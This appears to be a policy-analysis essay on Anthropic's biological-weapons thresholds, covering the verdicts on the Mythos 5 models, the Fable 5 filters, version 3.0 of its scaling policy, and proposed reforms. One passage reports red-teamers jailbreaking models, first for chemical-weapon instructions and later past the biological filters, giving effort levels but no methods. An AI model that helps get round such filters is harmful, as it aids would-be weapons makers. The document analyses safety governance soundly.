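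Both tests measure skills that someone designing a novel weapon would need, but a model could have them and still be far from able to guide a whole project. Anthropic calls each test an "early indicator, necessary but insufficient". A low score would therefore have been more informative than a high one, as with the rule-out tests for novices.

### Why Anthropic stopped short of CB-2

Anthropic's main reasons were two weaknesses in the model. It reliably recombined published ideas but rarely produced anything reviewers considered new. It also showed poor strategic judgement, tending to accept whatever plan a user proposed and missing how errors build up over a long project. Anthropic added that AI systems usually do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and that getting the best science out of a model still takes a lot of expertise.

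These are good reasons to doubt that the model can replace a leading specialist, but weaker reasons to doubt that it is dangerous. A well-resourced team may already employ people who can have the ideas and catch the mistakes, and Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up such a team and materially raise its chance of success. The CB-2 threshold depends on whether the model can substitute for an expert. Much of the risk Anthropic describes comes from speeding up experts a team already has, and a model could do a great deal of that without reaching CB-2.

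Anthropic also acknowledged that it could not check whether the model's biological designs would work. The novice threshold has a similar problem, because nobody can safely test whether a beginner would succeed. Anthropic responded to that uncertainty by treating the novice threshold as crossed. For CB-2, it listed its inability to check the designs directly after the weaknesses that kept the model below the threshold. But an untested design may work or fail, so this inability is not evidence that the model is above or below the threshold.

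The choice between substitution and acceleration also affects security. ASL-3 security does not cover state programmes that target Anthropic, because the company assumed that its models would add little to what they can do. Anthropic now thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers, so that reason no longer holds. It kept its ASL-3 security controls, but conceded that a determined and sophisticated state could have a significant chance of accessing the unfiltered model, for example by stealing its weights. Anthropic did not believe that states were prioritising such an attempt, and it was working on further protections. It rated the overall risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model and with significant uncertainty.

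### The filters on Fable 5

Since May 2025, Anthropic's biology filters had blocked only a narrow range of questions related to weapons. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it was "no longer certain that blocking this narrow selection is enough". It worried about well-resourced attackers seeking help with high-risk research, and about models becoming better at real scientific work. Anthropic had been unsure in 2025 whether a model was dangerous, but it now believed the model could help a capable attacker and was unsure whether its existing filters would prevent this.

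Fable 5 launched with filters that caught almost all biology questions and most chemistry questions. In Anthropic's apps, these questions went to the older, less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and users saw a notice. Developers who connected to Fable 5 directly got a refusal by default, unless they had set up a fallback. The filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions across all subjects, including cybersecurity, but that average understates how often they affected biologists.

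A block on all biology harms users much less if their questions go to another model than if they are refused. A student who asks how cells divide gets Opus 4.8's answer instead of Fable 5's, which matters much less than it would to a researcher who needs Fable 5's particular strengths. An attacker can also still get whatever help Opus 4.8 will give, though that model has the narrow weapons filters.

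Anthropic defended the broad block by arguing that more precise filters would have taken weeks or months to develop, and that nobody could have used Fable 5 in the meantime. This defence is fair if the release itself was justified, because programmers and lawyers gained access sooner and biologists were no worse off than before. It doesn't address the objection that Anthropic should have waited to release the model.

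Access to both models stopped on 12 June, soon after launch, following a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic later restored access. On 7 August it announced the narrower filter that cut interventions in biology by about 85%. Staff had rewritten the rules for what the filter should block, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the filter on new examples. People could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical questions.

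The new filter still blocks dual-use research, including virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology and drug development, as Anthropic admitted. Harmful and legitimate work can look identical in these fields. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on a toxin in snake venom. An attacker can describe a dangerous project as ordinary research, and a filter that checks only the conversation often cannot distinguish the two. Anthropic's solution is to vet researchers and give those it approves access to versions with looser filters.

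Anthropic checked that the narrower filter would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but it did not publish how much of that content the old and new filters miss. Outsiders can see that the burden on users fell sharply, but they have to trust Anthropic that protection did not also fall. The filters also had a commercial cost. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions.

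### The verdicts on Mythos 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic lists an updated novel-weapons threshold among the policy changes in its August 2026 Risk Report. But the system cards for Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September define CB-2 in nearly the same words, so comparing their verdicts is fair.

On 1 September Anthropic determined that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2 either. Experts rated the model's uplift on a scale from 0 to 4, where 3 means help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's and 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2, and those who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 no higher than Mythos 5. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4, the rating closest to the definition of CB-2.

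Anthropic repeated the rice exercise in September, and ran a similar exercise with new tasks for Mythos 5.2 in November.

| | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Protecting rice from an engineered fungus | The same | One on viruses that infect bacteria, one on rare earths |
| Best results | Two generalist teams | Specialists, by a small margin | A team of specialists in these viruses |
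| Estimated time without the model | 72.5 working days | Not given | 15 working days |
| Participants who thought the task impossible without it | Not given | 7 of 9 | 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 |

In September the specialist teams did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and one generalist team received the highest score for innovation. The reversal is unsurprising with so few teams. Together, the two rounds are consistent with a model that closes most, but not all, of the gap between generalists and specialists on this task.

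Anthropic found two further disqualifying weaknesses in Mythos 5.1. The model almost never invented sources any more, but it sometimes misreported the findings of real ones, an error that only someone who knows the field would notice. It also stated guesses too confidently and wrote laboratory plans that ignored limits on space and staff. However, the testers had mostly used an earlier, helpful-only version, and Anthropic suspected that these weaknesses were more pronounced in it than in the final model. The final model may therefore be somewhat closer to CB-2 than the testing suggested. Anthropic accepted that this modestly reduced its confidence, and kept the broader filters on Fable 5.1.

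The verdict was the same for Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's results, including that no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders' estimate rose to 15 working days, from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed that CB-2 had not been reached, but complained that Anthropic had never explained what higher number would have changed its verdict. He also doubted that the method would catch a real jump in ability before it mattered, because each model is only modestly better than the last and so never looks like the one that crosses the threshold. OpenAI had similarly warned in July 2025 that several small gains could add up to High capability.

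Fable 5.2 still launched with strong biology filters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited biomedical organisations to apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through an expanded verification programme. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company was pausing general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Fable's filters cover cybersecurity as well as biology, so the pause does not necessarily reflect new concern about weapons.

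### An outside review of the Mythos 5.1 verdict

A group of outside reviewers examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and agreed that the model probably had not reached CB-2, but they were less comfortable with how Anthropic had reached that conclusion.

One of the reviewers' concerns was that the verdict depends heavily on a few people's opinions. They thought fewer than ten experts may have done the red-teaming, with only three assessing chemistry. One of those three gave the model 0 while the other two rated it close to a specialist, so replacing a single person could have changed the assessment considerably. The reviewers wanted Anthropic to recruit more experts and develop new automated tests, since they had found no new one for CB-2 since May.

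The reviewers also suspected that the RNA test underestimates the model. Anthropic allowed it one million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write), which would cost about $50 at Fable 5.1's prices. A scientist with the relevant skills earns roughly $150 to $250 an hour and had up to three hours. The reviewers estimated that the human participants had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, and asked Anthropic to show how the score changes with a larger budget. Anthropic ran a version with 24 hours and two million tokens, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. But in that version it also received eight earlier attempts to learn from, so the improvement may not come from the extra time.

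The reviewers objected most strongly to the lack of an independent check. Anthropic had given outside testers a near-final version of the model to assess other risks, but disclosed no similar assessment for chemical and biological weapons. Frontier Design Group ran the rice exercise with Anthropic, and independent experts graded it, but none of them publicly said whether the model had crossed the threshold. An independent check matters more for CB-2 than for CB-1, because a company that declares a borderline model below a threshold is asking the public to rely on its judgement. There is little need for outside confirmation when the company already treats the threshold as crossed.

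### Would intermediate warning levels help?

Another commentator argued more broadly from the Mythos 5 verdict that defining a threshold by an end result biases companies towards concluding that it has not been crossed, and that a company could wrongly reach this conclusion in good faith. Showing that a model has crossed CB-2 requires evidence that it could help a team through an entire weapons project, which no ethical test can provide, whereas a company can conclude that it has not by pointing to just one part of the project where the model seems weak.

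Some arithmetic supports the first half of the argument. Suppose a project needs five separate abilities, and a company is 90% sure that its model has each one. If those judgements are independent, the company can be only 59% sure that the model has all five. It is therefore hard to prove that a model has crossed the threshold, even when it does well on every test. But if the company declares that the model lacks at least one of the abilities, it has only a 41% chance of being right. An apparent weakness shows that the model is below the threshold only if the company is confident that the weakness is real and that the model's users could not make up for it.

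The novice threshold, CB-1, is a problem for the argument, though, because it is also defined by an end result that nobody can safely test, and Anthropic has leaned towards judging it crossed. The definition makes it difficult to prove either that a model has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't, and the bias comes from what Anthropic does when it has no proof. Anthropic could remove much of the bias at CB-2 by adopting the default it already uses at CB-1.

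The commentator proposes keeping the thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels below them. Each level would cover a particular bottleneck in the work and depend on something a company can measure, such as how much time a model saves or how often a person has to correct it. The company would specify in advance which result triggers each level and commit to the protections that follow. Partial evidence would then be enough for a response, and a company that wanted to do nothing would have to justify that decision. Google's alert thresholds already work partly like this, but without fixed safeguards.

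The scheme would have made Anthropic's decision in June easier to predict. Anthropic expanded its filters at its own discretion and could have removed them without reversing any verdict. A level for "substantially speeds up expert teams" would have described Anthropic's concern much better than CB-2 does.

Choosing the trigger would be difficult, and the commentator did not claim the expertise to do it. If Anthropic had promised broad filters for any model that let a team finish an exercise at least ten times as fast, Mythos 5 would have met the condition in June, with an estimated 36-fold speedup. Mythos 5.2, a more capable model, would have missed it in November, with an estimated 7.5-fold speedup (15 working days cut to two). The difference probably comes more from the new tasks than from the models. A workable trigger needs the same task, similar participants and enough teams to give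 a stable result. Anthropic's exercises have not yet met all three requirements. Each new level would also have a middle zone where the company could not tell whether a model had reached it. A wrong call there would be less serious than at CB-2 if the levels were close together and each added only modest protections.

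## Whether thresholds still mean anything

By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were applying biological safeguards to nearly every new model, including the smallest, without firm evidence that any of these models could guide a novice in making a biological weapon. Some critics conclude that the capability threshold no longer determines which models get safeguards. Some of these critics think the companies exaggerate the danger, and others think the companies are far too relaxed about it.

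Their charge combines three arguments. The first is that when the safeguards apply depends on a company's own doubt rather than on the threshold. The second is that nobody will find a threshold convincing if no one can show that a model has crossed it. The third is that companies gain from announcing a danger they never have to prove.

### Does the threshold decide anything?

The argument about doubt has three premises:

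1. A company applies the safeguards when it cannot show that a model is below the threshold.
2. Whether it can show this depends on which tests it runs and how small a chance of danger it will accept.
3. The company chooses both, and announces neither in advance.

If these claims are true, two companies could adopt the same threshold, test the same model and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking its policy. Stein-Perlman argued much of this in 2025, when he complained that outsiders could not tell what result would have changed Anthropic's decisions. His complaint has some support, since Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 4 on middle-zone virology scores and OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, but not o3, as High.

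Anthropic largely accepts the third premise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company cannot yet specify in detail, in advance, which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

The problem gets worse as models saturate the tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 finding that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. The model had saturated most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The finding may well have been right, but a survey like this has no obvious pass mark.

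The wording of a threshold still matters, though, because it determines what a company has to be unsure about. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". The old version covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, as The Next Web reported, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Two weeks later Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which it thought could significantly help a well-resourced team but could not replace a leading specialist.

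Mythos 5 would probably have met the threshold under the old wording but did not meet it under the new wording, so the threshold did affect the verdict. However, the company applying the threshold was also free to change it, and was probably already testing the model when it did.

### A verdict that persuades nobody

In its February 2026 account of the policy's first two and a half years, Anthropic says it originally hoped to use its thresholds to build agreement about risk as well as to trigger its own safeguards. When a model reached an important threshold, the company would apply these safeguards, then take its evidence to other developers and governments and urge them to act too.

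This plan needs evidence that would persuade people who are not already worried, and Anthropic admits it mostly lacked it. Its models had entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", where quick tests don't support a strong argument that the risk is either low or high. Anthropic took precautions, but found that its internal uncertainty gave it "a weak external case" for industry-wide action.

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the 2024 primer on if-then commitments, later joined Anthropic and led the rewrite of its policy. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes a "grey zone" where a company can't make a good case that risk is low, but also can't make a widely convincing case that it is high. Suppose a company adds safeguards unless the chance that a model is dangerous is below 5%, while a sceptical legislator wants at least an 80% chance before passing a law. If the chance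 is 20%, the company adds safeguards but the legislator does nothing.

The grey zone can be wider than the middle zone on a test because it also depends on who has to be convinced. A result that satisfies a company's own scientists may not satisfy a rival or a government. Karnofsky expects AI companies to spend a long time in the grey zone, and by his account Anthropic was still in it more than nine months after activating ASL-3.

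Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that models would cross early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risk, but late enough for a campaign for global action to have a realistic chance. If those two points are years apart, a company that stops at the earlier one accepts all the disadvantages of stopping and convinces few people that global action is needed. He expects that most observers would see this as "crying wolf", and that some rivals would treat it as an opportunity.

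But the legislator's 80% is also a choice. Governments regulate many hazards that are very unlikely in any given year. The US nuclear regulator, for example, requires reactor designs to keep the expected frequency of core damage below about once in 10,000 years. A regulator used to such figures would take seriously a 20% chance that a widely used product could help a novice cause a pandemic, even after allowing for how few people would try. Anthropic and OpenAI have never given governments a figure like this. The weakness of their case may therefore come from how they presented their doubt as well as from the doubt itself.

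Some people outside the companies also cite these verdicts. In April 2026, more than 100 experts met in California to discuss how AI affects nuclear and biological weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* describes the meeting and gives as a reason for concern that several companies had added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices.

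Thresholds have also influenced the law. Anthropic credits policies like its own with informing early transparency rules in California, New York and the European Union. Lawmakers adopted these rules though no company had shown that a model had crossed a biological threshold. But Karnofsky concedes that nobody has come close to a law that demands specific, ambitious protections or a pause.

It is hard to know how much a clear finding would have changed this. Anthropic also blames a political shift towards competitiveness and economic growth, which might have been just as great an obstacle if the case had been strong.

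Other kinds of evidence may be easier for governments to use. In September 2026, Anthropic reported blocking scientists who had used its models in ways that could support weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Such a case cannot show how much the model helped, but legislators can see why it matters without understanding a virology benchmark.

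### Boasting and cheap caution

People who doubt that chatbots add much to biological risk can give a commercial explanation for the "cannot rule out" verdicts. A company that says its model might help to build a weapon also implies that the model is extraordinarily capable. The phrase commits the company to very little, and nobody can disprove the claim because the decisive experiment would be unethical. Sceptics can also cite the largest laboratory trial, which found no significant benefit from AI for novices.

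Critics who think the companies are too lax suspect a different motive, which is to look responsible without giving up anything important. In their view, a company releases its model on schedule and adds a filter that a determined attacker can get around. Anthropic itself writes that it put ASL-3 in place at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company".

The advertising explanation fits a first announcement better than a long series of them, because a label that goes on every product, even the cheapest, does little to advertise any of them. xAI also made no comparable announcement for Grok 4, which had biology scores similar to GPT-5's, though it would have had good reason to if the label were easy and valuable publicity.

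A company's actions after it announces a precaution are better evidence of sincerity than the announcement, which an insincere company could easily copy. Such a company would be less willing to copy filters that annoy paying customers. Fable 5's broad filters were evidently a burden, since *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic soon loosened them to reduce false alarms. A company interested only in appearances would probably not have chosen such filters. The novice-level filters interfere with much less, so they are weaker evidence of sincerity.

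How much protection the safeguards provide is also in dispute. In a comment on Karnofsky's essay, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, estimated that anyone can jailbreak any current model with roughly ten hours of effort. Ten hours would barely slow someone prepared to spend months on a weapon. Habryka was thinking of a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and another commenter pointed out that Anthropic's filters did not cover chemical weapons at the time. A member of the team behind that jailbreak agreed, but added that the team had later bypassed the biological filters too, with around 40 hours of work. Anthropic fixed that flaw after the team reported it.

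Forty hours is still a small part of a weapons project. But the people who spent them were skilled at breaking filters, and an attacker who repeatedly probes for a weakness gives the company more chances to detect the attempt through monitoring. Habryka admitted that he had spent only about five hours on the subject and might be wrong. His objection is a good reason not to call the filters a solution, but it does not show that they are only for show.

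### When caution is expensive

Karnofsky's essay gives critics a stronger argument than either suspicion about motives, because it describes pressure in the opposite direction. Under the 2025 policy, people at Anthropic generally understood that a model at one of the higher thresholds would need protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection within about two years without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something with a similar effect. The company's leadership thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds in that time.

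He writes that he felt an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to conclude that the company's protections were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure. GovAI agrees that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, and that this could mislead the public about the risk.

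The pattern of verdicts is at least consistent with this worry:

| Threshold | What a model past it would need | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Novice weapons, 2025 policy | ASL-3, which Anthropic had already prepared | Treated as crossed |
| CBRN-4, 2025 policy | Protection against state-backed attackers, probably meaning a long pause | Ruled out for Opus 4 |
| Novel weapons (CB-2), 2026 policy | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more uses | Not crossed by Mythos 5 |

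Anthropic leaned towards caution when the burden was manageable, but towards reassurance when caution would have been ruinous. The evidence may also explain the difference, because the higher thresholds describe greater abilities, and Opus 4 did much worse on tests for CBRN-4 than on tests of whether it could help novices.

The CB-2 case helps distinguish between these explanations. By June 2026 Anthropic had removed the implied promise to pause, so finding that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2 would have had much milder consequences for the company than before. It would have had to extend its filters, which it did for Fable 5 anyway, and give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. Anthropic still found that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, so fear of a pause cannot have been the reason.

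Anthropic still had a smaller incentive to avoid declaring CB-2 crossed. It recommends that any developer with a model past CB-2 have security roughly at Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND that aims to stop theft by states. It also promises to discuss in its Risk Reports whether it meets such recommendations. If it had declared the threshold crossed, Anthropic would therefore have had to address publicly how far its security fell short of its own recommendation.

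### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it had to, but a footnote allowed the company to lower its requirements if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections.

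Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the implied promise. Its stricter standards are now recommendations to the whole industry, mainly that developers should make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold.

It also introduced two documents. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public, nonbinding goals that Anthropic considers ambitious but achievable. The Risk Report, due every three to six months, describes how dangerous the company thinks its models are and why it is going ahead with them. Karnofsky expects these reports to be more honest than the old assessments, because Anthropic can now admit that a risk is high without automatically triggering a pause.

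In its first report, in February, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as very low, but it had not considered the contractor platforms that ran without biological filters. In August it revised that rating to low, The Next Web reported. A yes-or-no threshold would not have allowed this kind of correction. But Anthropic has not defined "low" and "very low" numerically, so readers can't tell how much its estimate rose.

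Habryka answered that the change broke a promise. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that he had warned them its higher security goals were unachievable. He concluded, "If-then commitments are dead. There are no ifs, there are also no thens." He argued that no clear tests had emerged to supply the conditions, and that companies would not accept the consequences. He wanted people who work on AI safety to stop designing conditional promises and campaign for rules that take effect at once, such as legal liability for harm caused by AI and limits on building data centres.

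Karnofsky replied that a voluntary pause had never been a main goal, and that his earlier writing had always relied on governments to act. He agreed that political support for slowing AI had fallen well short of his hopes, but thought this counted even more against campaigning for an immediate pause, which requires more of politicians than a conditional promise does. His reply makes a fair point about politics, but it is a weaker answer to people who made decisions because Anthropic's staff had told them the policy was binding.

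Other critics asked who decides whether an argument is strong. Each developer currently judges its own, and seems very unlikely to conclude that its argument for a finished product is weak. A developer willing to stop because its argument was weak would probably have stopped anyway.

GovAI's researchers disliked version 3.0 at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they preferred an honest statement to a promise the company would not keep. They still worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing anything in return.

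### What the threshold built

The best defence of the novice threshold is that it produced safeguards. Karnofsky believes that without something very like the policy, Anthropic would not have achieved its current resistance to biological jailbreaks. Researchers prioritised the Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy created a need for them. Many other people then had to cooperate, though most had other priorities and some had their own views about what was dangerous. Engineers had to fit the filters into working products and keep them cheap, while other staff handled complaints, judged exemption requests and made sure partner companies ran the same filters.

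A written threshold gave them a common deadline. It still had some effect afterwards, because staff who wanted to weaken a filter knew that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next public report. The possibility that the company would soon be unable to release a model without the filters was enough to produce these effects, even without proof that a model was dangerous.

Karnofsky helped to invent these policies and has an interest in their success. But he admits he is "pretty uncertain" whether the jailbreak work deserved all the effort it received, and he suspects that the security work distracted from duller improvements. Nobody can know what Anthropic would have built if the threshold had not existed in 2024, but his account is plausible because companies rarely prioritize filters that annoy customers unless something pushes them to.

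The defence answers the claim that thresholds make no difference, but it does not show that the public learns anything about a model from a verdict. A deadline that was not tied to a capability might have worked as well, and Anthropic's Roadmap is a small test of this. In February 2026 the company set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all its bounty hunters combined, by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run from April to September. However, Anthropic had chosen a goal it thought it could reach, and it judged the result itself. A threshold that holds up a release still puts more pressure on the company, because missing a Roadmap goal would bring it only some embarrassment.

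### Stating the probability

Companies could answer the argument about doubt most directly by publishing their doubt as a number. If Anthropic had estimated a 20% chance that Opus 4 was above the novice threshold and a 4% chance that Sonnet 4 was, and had said that it added safeguards above 5%, readers would have understood why it treated the two models differently. They could also have asked OpenAI for its estimate for o3.

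In a related criticism, a risk management specialist argued in 2023 that AI companies had set capability thresholds in these policies without saying how much risk they would tolerate. Other dangerous industries, he said, first decide how much risk is acceptable, then show that they are below that level. He suggested that forecasters and experts in AI and risk management work together to estimate, for example, the yearly chance that someone steals a model and uses it to build a weapon.

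The numbers would be rough. Forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in the 2025 laboratory trial. No one would ever learn whether a retired model had been above the threshold, so it would be hard to tell how accurate a company's estimates were. Companies could partly get around this by also forecasting results that can be checked, such as the outcome of the next trial. Even poor estimates would show whether a company applied the same standard to each of its models, which the phrase "cannot rule out" does not.

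### Fixing the tests in advance

A rule-out standard can be precise without requiring proof of danger. If a company announces that every model will get the safeguards unless it scores below 50% on a particular test, anyone who sees the score can check the decision. If Anthropic's 50% line on its long virology tasks had been a binding rule, it would have put both Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 under ASL-3.

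Anthropic objects that the tests improve too quickly for a policy to name them. That is a reason not to fix them for years, but it doesn't justify leaving them open until the results arrive. A company could register its tests and pass marks for each model before testing begins, as the laboratory trial's team registered its main measure. It could publish the pass marks but keep the questions secret, so that they don't help an attacker or end up in training data.

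Saturation is the more serious difficulty. Once every leading model passes a fixed test, the test no longer distinguishes between them. The rule would still be clear and enforceable, but it would amount to "every leading model gets these safeguards", and a company could adopt that as its policy. This may be the most honest description of the novice threshold since late 2025. Adopting it would also let the company stop implying, with each release, that it had discovered something about the new model.

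### Bringing in outside auditors

An auditor with access to the private results could check whether a company's doubt was genuine and whether it had treated similar models alike. MCNAIR, the group that reviewed the verdict on Mythos 5.1, had only public evidence. Under Anthropic's rules for a full external review, by contrast, reviewers see everything the law allows and can publish their disagreements. They must have no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days.

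But Anthropic has to commission such a review only if it heavily redacts a report on a model that it believes can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. An inconclusive finding about biological weapons does not require one by itself. Since April 2026 the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review, but it had not done so by mid-August, according to The Next Web.

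Karnofsky defends the high bar by arguing that outside review is still an experiment, and that an unreasonable reviewer could do damage that the company could not easily counter without revealing secrets. Independent reviewers are also scarce, because many people in AI safety have friends at Anthropic or hope for donations from its staff. These are reasons to begin with a narrow review. An auditor could start with a single question, such as whether the evidence on one model supports the verdict, rather than rate the whole company.

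An audit would mainly address the suspicion that companies choose verdicts to suit themselves. It would do less to answer the argument that the verdicts persuade nobody, since an honest auditor might also find the same tests inconclusive. But a government may take "we cannot rule this out" more seriously from an independent auditor than from the company selling the model.

### Giving the verdict an expiry date

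Anthropic called its decision on Opus 4 provisional but set no date for revisiting it, and retired the model without resolving the question. A company could instead let each precautionary decision expire after, say, a year. To renew it, the company would have to publish its current estimate of the danger, any new evidence, and the result that would change its mind.

The safeguards should not lapse automatically. If they did, a company could remove protection from a dangerous model by missing a deadline, and those who wanted to keep the filters would have to prove they were needed. Only the stated reason for the safeguards should expire. A company that didn't renew it would have to describe the filters as a general precaution rather than a response to that model's abilities.

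Renewal could easily become a formality, with companies copying the same paragraph from one report to the next. The requirement to name a result that would change the decision makes this harder, especially if an auditor checks whether the company looked for that result. Anthropic already publishes a Risk Report at least twice a year, so it would not need a new process. The extra work would be modest for the few frontier models but hard to justify for every older model still on sale, which is a reason to let one renewal cover a group of similar models.
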